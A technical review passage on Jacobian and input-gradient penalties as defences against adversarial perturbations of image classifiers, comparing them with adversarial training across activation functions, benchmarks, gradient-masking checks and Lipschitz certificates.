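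An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows every pixel to change by eight grey levels, at least 25 times those median distances. An L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is about 2.3 grey levels, and even the mild L∞ budget of 2/255 is two. If these ImageNet measurements carry over to other classifiers, the first-order argument is accurate only for perturbations far smaller than any standard budget. Szymkowiak and colleagues didn't measure networks trained with a Jacobian penalty, which might stay linear over larger distances.

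The linear prediction can still be useful beyond that range. On four ImageNet classifiers, DeepFool's first step would have changed the label of every image if the networks were linear. It changed only 8.5% to 39.4% of the labels, but the gap between the two logits typically closed by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. A step of 0.357 grey levels along the sign of a gradient, as in FGSM, moved the score in the predicted direction for almost every image, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount.

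Adversarial training didn't extend the linear range. Its median stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels for networks trained with L2 budgets from 0.03 to 5, while the response predicted by the Jacobian shrank about 41-fold. At the largest training budget, the actual response to random perturbations reached at most about 26 times the prediction, at a distance of 37 grey levels. A robust network's Jacobian can therefore greatly underestimate how much its features change further from the image.

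This seems to contradict Finlay and Oberman, who found adversarially trained networks much closer to linear, but the two groups measured the linear approximation's error differently. Finlay and Oberman used its absolute size, while Szymkowiak and colleagues compared it with the predicted change. If a network barely responds to perturbations, the error can be small in absolute terms and still be many times the predicted change. Whether the label changes depends on the absolute error, so a small Jacobian at the image protects the network only if this error also stays below the margin for every perturbation within the budget.

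## Why does the choice of activation function matter so much?

Training with a gradient penalty requires information about how each weight affects the network's input gradients. Smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU provide this information, but ReLU leaves out much of it. On ImageNet, a penalty applied only to clean photographs brought a network with smooth activations within five percentage points of adversarial training's robust accuracy, while a similar penalty ruined a ReLU network's performance.

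### One hidden unit

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output:

f = a · φ(z), where z = wx + b

and φ is the activation function. The output's slope is a·w·φ′(z), so a penalty on the squared slope is a²w²φ′(z)². Its derivatives with respect to the three parameters are

- for the output weight a: 2aw²φ′²
- for the input weight w: 2a²wφ′² + 2a²w²x·φ′φ″
- for the bias b: 2a²w²·φ′φ″.

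The bias changes the slope only by moving z to a place where φ is steeper or flatter, so the penalty's derivative with respect to the bias contains φ″. For ReLU, φ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. This is why the penalty provides no gradient to a ReLU network's biases and can only push its weights to shrink. Moving the kink might flatten the function with less loss of accuracy, but the penalty's gradient doesn't reflect that option.

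The next table uses a = 1, w = 2, b = −0.9 and x = 0.5, so z is 0.1, just above ReLU's kink.

| Activation | Slope | Penalty | Derivative of the penalty with respect to b | Penalty at b = −1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 1.16 | 1.34 | 3.66 | 0.71 |
| SiLU | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.19 | 0.81 |

Lowering the bias to −1.1 switches the ReLU unit off and removes its entire penalty, even though the penalty's derivative with respect to the bias is zero. The reverse is worse for training, because if the ordinary loss pushes the bias back up, the penalty jumps from 0 to 4, which the derivative also fails to predict. For GELU and SiLU, the derivative predicts the change fairly well.

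Smoothness may also help because it lets a penalty at the image reflect some of the steepness nearby. At b = −1.1, the ReLU unit has zero slope at x = 0.5, although its slope is 2 everywhere above x = 0.55. The SiLU unit has a slope of 0.90 at x = 0.5.

All this applies to a penalty on the logits' slopes. An input-gradient penalty multiplies the slope by the derivative of the loss, ℓ′(f), and the product's derivative with respect to the bias is

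ℓ″(f)·a²wφ′² + ℓ′(f)·a·w·φ″.

The term with ℓ″ remains in a ReLU network, but it describes how the bias changes the network's confidence, not how it changes the slope of the logits.

Adversarial training avoids the problem because it never has to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights. It uses the input gradient only to construct the attacked image, then holds that image fixed while it updates the weights.

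### The same network with three activation functions

Finlay and Oberman and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had both raised the concern about ReLU, but neither team measured its effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, ran a controlled test. They use an input-gradient penalty, not a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, and apply it only to natural images:

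loss = λ_CE × cross-entropy + λ_GN × (ε/σ) × L1 norm of the cross-entropy's gradient.

Here ε is the L∞ budget, 4/255. The software divides pixel values by σ = 0.225 before they enter the network, so ε/σ is the budget in the network's input units. When both weights are 1, the formula is the earlier first-order estimate of the loss under an L∞ attack.

They took a pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs. This reduced its accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the modified networks normally for three epochs (passes through the data), and did the same with the ReLU version for consistency. Then they trained copies of all three for 50 epochs, either with the penalty or with adversarial training using three PGD steps. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

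| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing the activation function raises robust accuracy by more than 23 points in networks trained with the Jacobian penalty, but by less than two points in adversarially trained networks. With GELU or SiLU, the penalised networks come within three points of the adversarially trained ones in robust accuracy and have slightly higher clean accuracy.

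The ReLU network reached only 16.94% clean accuracy, so training failed at this penalty weight. A milder penalty would presumably have left it more accurate, and Hoffman and colleagues' penalty did help ReLU networks withstand larger perturbations. The test therefore shows only that a ReLU network can't cope with a penalty strong enough to rival adversarial training, not that gradient penalties are useless with ReLU. This also fits what Varga and colleagues found. They saw no trouble from ReLU's kinks, but they were tuning their penalties for clean accuracy.

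No other group appears to have repeated the comparison. The closest thing to a challenge is *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which aims to protect the maps that show which pixels influenced a decision. It reports competitive results for such maps on vision transformers with ReLU, and concludes that the activation function need not limit them. This is little evidence about whether an attacker can change the predicted class.

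### A penalised transformer on ImageNet

The main experiment uses Swin-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. Its standard activation function is GELU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a pretrained network and trained it for 100 epochs with λ_CE = 0.8 and λ_GN = 1.2. For comparison, they trained the same network adversarially, using the recipe that had produced the best ImageNet results at the time.

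| Training | Clean | AutoAttack at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieves 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with 63% of the computation per batch. It lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 7.0 for adversarial training. The near-tie at 1/255 and 2/255 may make the penalty look better than it is, because the adversarial training used a budget of 4/255 and might have done better at these small budgets with a smaller training budget.

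The gap widens as the budget grows. Under 100-step PGD it stays below ten points at every budget up to 32/255, partly because both networks' accuracy falls towards zero. Noack et al. and Finlay and Oberman found the same pattern, but their penalised networks fell behind at smaller budgets.

Single-step adversarial training with FGSM would take even less computation than the penalty. By the paper's count, ordinary training needs two passes through the network per batch, the penalty five and three-step adversarial training eight, so FGSM training should need four. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network with FGSM from random starting points, it became robust only to FGSM. At epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Even before this collapse, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network. The penalised network did not collapse in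 this way, although the penalty and FGSM training are nearly equivalent to first order.

### The optimiser and the penalty weight

Smooth activations weren't enough on their own. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say that training also needed a starting learning rate of only 10⁻⁵ and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The gradient norm changes drastically early in training, and without these precautions even smooth networks' accuracy collapsed at the penalty weights needed to rival adversarial training. The researchers also raised the penalty weight gradually over the first five epochs and used half the main learning rate of the adversarial training recipe.

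They suggest that the choice of optimiser may be another reason earlier penalties disappointed. That is plausible, but they give no accuracy figures for the failed runs, so we can't compare the optimiser's effect with the activation function's.

To trace the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, they trained the finished Swin network for another 30 epochs at different penalty weights, keeping λ_CE + λ_GN equal to 2. Raising λ_GN from 1.2 to 1.4 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.58% to 52.48%, the highest in the sweep, but reduced clean accuracy from 77.78% to 76.28%. The adversarially trained network has higher clean and robust accuracy than this, so a stronger penalty can't close the gap.

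### Could masked gradients explain the result?

A penalty on the loss gradient is an obvious candidate for gradient masking. AutoAttack already guards against this, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made several further checks on the penalised Swin-B:

- Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points.
- An extended version of AutoAttack, with more attacks and objectives, raised it by 0.08 points.
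- Accuracy under PGD settled as the number of steps grew, and fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.
- Adversarial images made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, compared with about 54% for images made with its own gradients.

The last result is the most informative. If the penalised network's gradients were misleading, images made with another network's gradients should fool it more often than images made with its own, but the opposite happened. Together with the AutoAttack results, these checks make masking an unlikely explanation.

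### Where the remaining gap comes from

The two defended networks are almost indistinguishable at the clean images. The loss gradient has an average L2 norm of 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 in the undefended network. The largest second derivative of the loss in any direction averages 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million without a defence.

The two networks behave differently away from the clean images. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from each clean image towards an attacked version of it, the loss, its gradient and its curvature all grew faster in the penalised network. They also used straight-line interpolation to predict the loss between two random points within the budget, and the average squared error was 2.3 times as large with the penalty as with adversarial training. They suggest that the penalty overfits to the clean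 images, making the network smooth at those points but less smooth around them. This is a mild form of the flat-spot problem described earlier.

If that is right, penalising the gradient at other points should help. Adding Gaussian noise to the images during ten further epochs raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.66% to 52.04% without lowering clean accuracy. After one further epoch with the penalty applied at attacked images, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, but its clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%. Both gains are small enough that the extra training alone might account for them.

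### Gradients that follow the edges of objects

The defended networks' gradients also tend to be larger at edges in the image. With either defence, the correlation between edge strength and a pixel's effect on the correct class's logit is +0.56 (on logarithmic scales). In the undefended Swin-B, the correlation is −0.45, and the pixels with the most effect tend to lie in flat areas.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a network to produce this pattern without penalising the gradient's size. Their extra loss term measures the angle between the gradient of a likely class's logit and a map of the image's edges. The resulting network had 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is about 62% of adversarial training's robust accuracy. JARN, which also shaped gradients to look like images, had almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

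They see this as evidence that edge-like gradients cause robustness. The evidence is incomplete, because an angle-based loss ignores the gradient's size but doesn't stop it from shrinking during training, and they report no average gradient norm for this network. The result also depended heavily on the exact form of the loss. Training made no progress when the loss used the gradient of the cross-entropy. When it used the absolute values of the logit's gradient, the network learned gradients with the right outline, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network wasn't robust.

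More recent work confirms the correlation on a wider range of models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, score a model by how well the edges in its gradient match those in the image. They tested 38 classifiers and vision-language models, using ten unlabelled images at a time. In 84% of the pairs they compared, the model with the better score was also more robust under attack; guessing would give 50%. The agreement between score and robustness fell substantially when they shuffled the positions of the gradient's values. The score could be a quick first check on a penalised network, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general theory linking edge alignment to robustness.

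### How sharply should the activation function bend?

GELU and SiLU are both smooth, but they bend at different rates, and smooth functions can come arbitrarily close to ReLU. Yu and colleagues varied the bend systematically. One of their three families is

φ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−αz)),

which is SiLU at α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. The largest value of |φ″| in this family is α/2. They trained networks with values from gentle to very sharp, using three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when the maximum |φ″| lay between 4 and 10, for both network architectures they tested and all three training methods.

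The table shows part of their comparison for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Maximum of \|φ″\| | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Family above, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Smoothness alone doesn't help adversarial training here, since SiLU is 3.3 points less robust than ReLU, though it was 1.8 points better than ReLU in the ImageNet test. The maximum |φ″| doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness either, because ELU has a higher maximum than GELU but is 8.6 points less robust. All the results come from single training runs, so the small difference between GELU and ReLU may be chance.

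Yu and colleagues explain the best range as a compromise. If φ bends too little, they argue, the network is too close to linear to represent complex functions. If it bends too sharply, the loss becomes very curved as a function of the weights, which other researchers have linked to poor generalisation. For the one-unit network with squared error ½(f − y)², the second derivative with respect to the bias is

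(aφ′)² + (f − y)·a·φ″,

so a large φ″ adds curvature wherever the network makes an error. They found this kind of curvature lowest in the same range of 4 to 10, but they measured it in networks trained without attacks, so its link to robust accuracy is indirect.

The argument about too little bending is flawed because networks with either activation function can represent the same things. The function with α = 14 is SiLU applied to 14z and divided by 14, so rescaling the weights of a network with one function can make it exactly match a network with the other. The difference must come from training, for example from the size of the initial weights or from weight decay.

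The range of 4 to 10 may also not apply to a gradient penalty, which Yu and colleagues didn't test. Every function in the family has a slope that rises from about 0 to about 1, so a larger φ″ means the slope changes over a narrower band. At α = 14 this band is a fourteenth as wide as SiLU's. A penalty would send a stronger signal to units inside the band but reach fewer of them, and it would reach none if the band shrank to zero width, as with ReLU. The best value for a penalty might therefore be lower.

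### Comparison with the best current defences

RobustBench ranks published defences by the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any stronger known attack has found. A copy of RobustBench's ImageNet table for L∞ attacks at 4/255, held by the software index Ecosyste.ms, includes two networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with the penalty.

| Rank | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
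| 1 | Swin-L, MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L, adversarial training | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 8 | Swin-B, adversarial training | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| 13 | Swin-L, input-gradient penalty | 79.36% | 53.82% |
| 15 | Swin-B, input-gradient penalty | 77.76% | 51.56% |

MIMIR prepares a network for adversarial training by having it reconstruct partly hidden images. The Swin-L trained with the penalty is 5.9 points behind MIMIR in robust accuracy and 0.7 points ahead in clean accuracy. Moving from Swin-B to the larger Swin-L added 2.3 points of robust accuracy with the penalty and 3.4 with adversarial training, so the penalty fell further behind.

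The table is not fully up to date. According to Ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard's files last changed in March 2025. The ranking also omits *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which applies adversarial training to much larger models and datasets, so the best published result is probably higher than 59.68%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) still counted the adversarially trained Swin-L among the state of the art. It reports a robust accuracy of 62.3% for that model, but on a sample of 1,000 images, so the figure isn't comparable with the leaderboard's 59.56%.

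On CIFAR-10, the penalty is much further from the best results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, with the penalty and measured 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their adversarially trained version, at 69.81% and 42.05%, is a weak baseline. RobustBench lists a PreActResNet-18 from 2020, trained with a fast form of adversarial training, at 79.84% and 43.93%, which beats the penalty on both measures. The leader on RobustBench, a far larger network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. The paper also doesn't name the activation function in its CIFAR-10 network. A PreActResNet-18 normally uses ReLU, so if the team kept it, a strong penalty can work with ReLU.

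## What does the penalty add to other training methods?

When the perturbation budget is so small that the network is linear within it, a form of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the spectral norm of the Jacobian, so combining the two adds nothing. At larger budgets, the two methods could complement each other. Several teams report that a derivative penalty improved a larger training recipe, but most tested the recipe with weak attacks or none, and few measured how much the penalty itself contributed.

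### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove the equivalence for an attacker who tries to move the logits f(x) as far as possible, in any direction. The training loss is

cross-entropy on the clean image + λ × largest ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ within the budget.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into cells. Within each cell the same units are active and the network is exactly linear. If the budget is small enough to keep every allowed δ inside the image's own cell, then f(x + δ) − f(x) = Jδ. Under an L2 budget of ε, the greatest possible length of Jδ is ε times the spectral norm of J, so the loss becomes

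cross-entropy on the clean image + λε × spectral norm of J.

This is a spectral-norm penalty with weight λε. The theorem also covers other norms. An operator norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a step, where the step and the result may be measured in different norms. "Data-dependent" means the penalty uses the Jacobian at each training image instead of a bound that holds for all inputs.

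The theorem also says that the attack and the penalty search for the worst direction in the same way, provided the attack's step size is unlimited. Each step then jumps to the edge of the budget in the direction of the current gradient. For a unit direction v, that gradient is proportional to JᵀJv, so the attack multiplies v by JᵀJ, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. This is the power method, a standard way to compute a spectral norm. For the toy classifier from the earlier sections, starting from (0.6, 0.8), it gives:

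| Step | Direction v | ‖Jv‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.17 |
| 1 | (0.83, 0.55) | 1.30 |
| 2 | (0.95, 0.32) | 1.38 |
| 3 | (0.99, 0.16) | 1.40 |

The direction approaches (1, 0) and the length approaches the spectral norm, √2.

But a step along (1, 0) is harmless if class 1 is correct, because it raises that class's logit and lowers class 3's. The opposite step is dangerous, though it moves the logits equally far. An attack that measures only this distance scores the two steps equally. Standard adversarial training maximises cross-entropy, which distinguishes them, and its first L2 step here points along (−0.87, 0.50). The theorem doesn't cover cross-entropy. The closest result is Wu and Li's approximate upper bound, which doesn't establish an equivalence.

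For some pairs of norms, the shared search can miss the worst direction. Tsyganov and colleagues give an example in which the attacker has an L2 budget and wants the largest change in any single output. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the search returns 1 instead of 2 from 29.5% of random starting points. By the theorem, the corresponding attack would get stuck at the same direction.

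### Where the two methods part

Roth and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide residual network. They tuned the penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm so that its clean accuracy matched that of adversarial training. Under a ten-step PGD attack, networks trained with the two methods were equally robust over a range of perturbation budgets. A penalty on each layer's spectral norm, which does not depend on the data, gave almost no protection.

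They also trained networks on mixtures of the two objectives, from pure adversarial training to the pure penalty, and found the results equivalent. This is the most direct evidence that the spectral-norm penalty adds nothing to adversarial training when the perturbation budget is small. However, the attack was only moderately strong, and the training budget was the smallest at which nearly every attacked image fooled an ordinary network. By their account, the penalty also takes as much computation as adversarial training with PGD.

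The equivalence should weaken as the budget grows, because adversarial training evaluates the network at the attacked image, while a derivative penalty uses only the slope at the clean one. Roth and colleagues found that both methods kept the network close to linear up to the training budget. Szymkowiak and colleagues found no such benefit from adversarial training, but Roth and colleagues measured absolute error and they did not. If the network curves within the budget, adversarial training can correct errors that the penalty misses. The curvature and local linearity penalties described earlier target the same errors.

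Roth and colleagues expected penalties that need less compute to do worse than the spectral norm, because the Frobenius norm limits sensitivity in the worst direction only indirectly and an input-gradient penalty corresponds to a single step of the power method. The evidence is mixed. In Tsyganov and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, the Frobenius penalty did slightly better under PGD than the spectral one, but the attack was too weak to show which is better. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' input-gradient penalty nearly matched adversarial training on ImageNet, so the prediction was too pessimistic for that penalty, possibly because an attack on the cross-entropy starts in exactly the direction that an input-gradient penalty measures, whether or not it is the Jacobian's most sensitive direction.

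### Combining the penalty with adversarial training

Jakubovitz and Giryes (and, separately, Hoffman and colleagues) reported gains from combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training, but the adversarial training they used was too weak to show what the penalty adds to a strong version. *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* (2023) argues for combining them because the penalty doesn't depend on any particular attack, and so stabilises the network against input changes in general. Its method, OTJR, guides the penalty using the direction in which an attack shifts the network's internal representation of an image.

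Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, combine two derivative penalties in a method called J-SIGR:

cross-entropy + 0.5 × squared loss gradient over unimportant pixels + 0.5 × ‖J‖_F².

The middle term lets the network respond to the pixels that matter. Liu and colleagues find the unimportant pixels by computing the Jacobian at a noisy copy of the image and using an adaptor to turn it into an image-like map. JARN, which uses a similar adaptor, had almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

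The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-20, a small residual network, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.4% | 39.1% |
| J-SIGR | 90.1% | 57.6% | 53.7% |

A loss of only two points of clean accuracy would be remarkable for this much robustness, but Liu and colleagues tested with seven steps of PGD, which is a weak attack, and didn't use AutoAttack. Their further checks are not reassuring. (In a separate comparison with other defences, they give 57.6% as the result under PGD, probably by copying the FGSM figure.)

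They report that accuracy stopped falling once PGD had 40 steps or a budget of 0.5, and take this as a sign that the robustness is real. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same mid-grey, so no classifier should score above 10%. If accuracy levelled off higher than that, the attack was missing adversarial examples that must exist. ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, fooled a larger J-SIGR network on 49% of 200 images, while white-box PGD fooled the ResNet-20 on 46%. A black-box attack doing about as well as a white-box one is another possible sign of gradient masking, though the two attacks may have used different budgets.

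The layer-by-layer Jacobian norms are also puzzling, because the undefended network has a smaller norm than the defended ones in every layer listed, often by a factor of more than ten. Liu and colleagues interpret the larger norms as a sign of robustness, whereas the argument for the penalty is that smaller norms make a network more robust. If they measured derivatives of the probabilities, the undefended network's confidence could explain its small norms.

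No experiment properly isolates the effect of the Jacobian term. The nearest comparison is between a network trained with a Jacobian penalty and adversarial training, which scored 54% under PGD, and one trained with gradient regularisation and a layer-wise Jacobian penalty, which scored 57%. That comparison doesn't include adversarial training or gradient regularisation alone. Liu and colleagues also varied the weight of the Jacobian term on MNIST and found that 0.5 worked best, but only under FGSM. It isn't clear whether J-SIGR includes adversarial training, because the published algorithm contains no attack but one table caption says the method was used "with AT".

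Liu and colleagues describe J-SIGR as computationally efficient but report no training times. Both penalties normally require double backpropagation, and the adaptor needs a second network to train against, so each training step should take considerably longer than an ordinary one.

### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many inputs. It suits an attacker who can't compute a new perturbation for each image. The Jacobian penalty has a natural connection to this attack. If the same δ is added to N images with Jacobians J₁ to J_N, then to first order

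sum of ‖J_i δ‖² ≤ ‖δ‖² × sum of ‖J_i‖_F².

The left side is the total squared movement of the logits, and the right side contains the quantity that the penalty reduces.

In 2021, Co, Rego and Lupu derived upper bounds of this general kind and tested the penalty in *Jacobian regularization for mitigating universal adversarial perturbations*. They report that the penalty made networks, at best, four times as robust to universal perturbations while maintaining performance on clean inputs.

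A universal attack is also weaker than the attacks in the earlier sections. An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image could always choose the universal one, so accuracy under the best universal attack is never lower than under the best image-by-image attack. Suppose one image's logits respond only to input 1 and another's only to input 2, both at a rate of 1. Separate steps of length ε can move each image's logits by ε, but a shared step of the same length, split equally between the two inputs, moves them by only about 0.71ε. The fourfold gain therefore may not hold against PGD or AutoAttack. A follow-up, *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks*, aims to reduce the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to universal perturbations.

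### Robot policies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, use a derivative penalty to train vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. They start from a pretrained model and improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks. To the usual loss they add

α × min(‖gradient of log p(action)‖², G) + β × squared change in the average action since the last update.

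The gradient is taken with respect to the observation. The negative log-probability of an action is the cross-entropy with that action as the label, so the α term is an input-gradient penalty capped at G. The cap prevents very large penalties, but above G the penalty no longer changes with the gradient, so it no longer pushes the gradient down at the most sensitive observations.

The tests use a robot simulator with five kinds of image disturbance (shifts, rotations, colour changes, occlusions and erased patches) and random noise in the actions. None of these is an adversarial attack. The table gives average success rates. RIPT-VLA is an existing reinforcement learning method without the two penalties. The curriculum raises the training noise as the model improves.

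| Test | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed images | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Noisy actions | 50.5% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Rotated images and noisy actions | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

The gain on disturbed images is small. OpenVLA-OFT, a model trained only on demonstrations, reached 80.6% on these images. On the combined test, the two penalties added half a point, and the curriculum added another 3.4 points.

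Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation on one of the simulator's four task suites, with rotated images and noisy actions. They report that removing either penalty lowered the success rate, but show the result only as a graph. The effect is probably small, because on the same suite with the same disturbances, RobustVLA succeeded in 83.0% of trials and RIPT-VLA in 82.2%. All the success rates on that test are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 trials per suite and a difference of about four trials.

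### Aligning gradients with features

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) penalises the gradient's direction instead of its size. It adds a term for each of the first three layers that is smallest when the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's features points in the same direction as the features. If the gradient at the input is exactly parallel to the image, a small change at right angles to the image doesn't affect the loss to first order. This resembles the normal alignment that Walker and colleagues studied.

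Lin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty alone, without adversarial training, so comparing them with an ordinary network isolates the penalty's effect. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over five runs. APGD is AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD, and targeted APGD tries to make the network predict particular wrong classes.

| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Penalty on one layer | Penalty on three layers |
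|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4% | 53.2% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 73.2% | 74.6% |
| Square Attack | 8.1% | 27.9% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| APGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 19.4% |

The penalty's large lead disappears under targeted APGD. Each network's robust accuracy is at most its lowest score. Across attacks with plausible results, the lowest score is 19.4% for the three-layer penalty and 21.6% for adversarial training, the latter under a variant of FGSM. The three-layer result varied by about seven points between runs, so the two are roughly equal. Penalising the second and third layers didn't help against the strongest attack.

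The drop from 74.6% to 19.4% suggests gradient masking. Lin and colleagues scale pixels to between −1 and 1, so adding a multiple of an image to itself mostly changes its contrast and rarely its class. The penalty turns the loss gradient towards the direction of the image, so attacks that follow the gradient also move in that direction. Lin and colleagues explain that DeepFool searches in this direction on their networks. It needed perturbations 20 to 30 times as large as usual, but this may only show that it searched in the wrong direction.

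These results are also limited because Lin and colleagues attacked only images that every network classified correctly beforehand, and they mention a slight drop in clean accuracy without giving figures. They list 86% to 88% accuracy under AutoAttack for every network, including the ordinary one. This can't be robust accuracy, because AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, which fooled the ordinary network on every image.

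### Language models

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The survey *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a penalty on the Jacobian with respect to these embeddings among training methods. The survey says that regularisation usually takes less computation than adversarial training but may be less effective against targeted attacks. This agrees with the results for images, but it is a general assessment of regularisation, not a measurement of the Jacobian penalty on a particular model.

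The case for the penalty is also weaker for text. An attacker who can edit only the text has to replace, add or remove whole tokens, and swapping one token for another can move its embedding a long way. A small derivative at the original embedding is a poor predictor of how much the output will change after such a large move.

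## Can smoothness guarantee robustness?

A Jacobian penalty measures sensitivity at the training images, but an attacker can change an image in any way the perturbation budget allows. A guarantee therefore needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits sensitivity throughout a region, and even a Jacobian that is zero at nearly every point doesn't ensure that such a limit exists.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an extreme example in which every pixel is rounded up to the nearest of 255 levels before it enters an undefended network. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the combined network's Jacobian is zero at almost every image, and so is any Jacobian penalty. Yet the network is about as easy to fool as before, because a change of a few levels passes through the rounding.

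Goodfellow criticized CLEVER, a score that estimates a Lipschitz constant from gradients at random points. On the staircase, all the sampled gradients would be zero, so CLEVER would rate the network as extremely robust. Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant, but random points still almost never land on a ramp. In Goodfellow's words, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The same objection applies to Finlay and Oberman's sampled bounds.

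### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Suppose the logits z have Lipschitz constant L under the Euclidean norm, so that for every input x and change δ

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖.

Let a be the change in the predicted class's logit and b the change in a rival's. The gap between the two logits changes by a − b, and |a − b| is at most √2 times √(a² + b²). The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 L ‖δ‖. It starts at the margin or higher, so no rival can overtake as long as

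‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

The toy classifier from the earlier sections has a margin of 3. It is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, √2, and the certified radius is 3 / (√2 × √2) = 1.5. The true distance to the nearest boundary is 2.0. We can recover this distance by using a separate constant for each rival class, as Murray (2026) also does in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The score gap to class 2 shrinks at a rate of at most √2 and the score gap to class 3 at a rate of at most 2, which gives radii of 2.12 and 2.0. The smaller radius is the exact distance.

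This resembles the first-order bound, but L covers every point an attacker could reach, so the result holds against any present or future attack. It guarantees only that the prediction is stable. If the network misclassifies an image, a certificate means that it also misclassifies every nearby image, so certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, which drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24.

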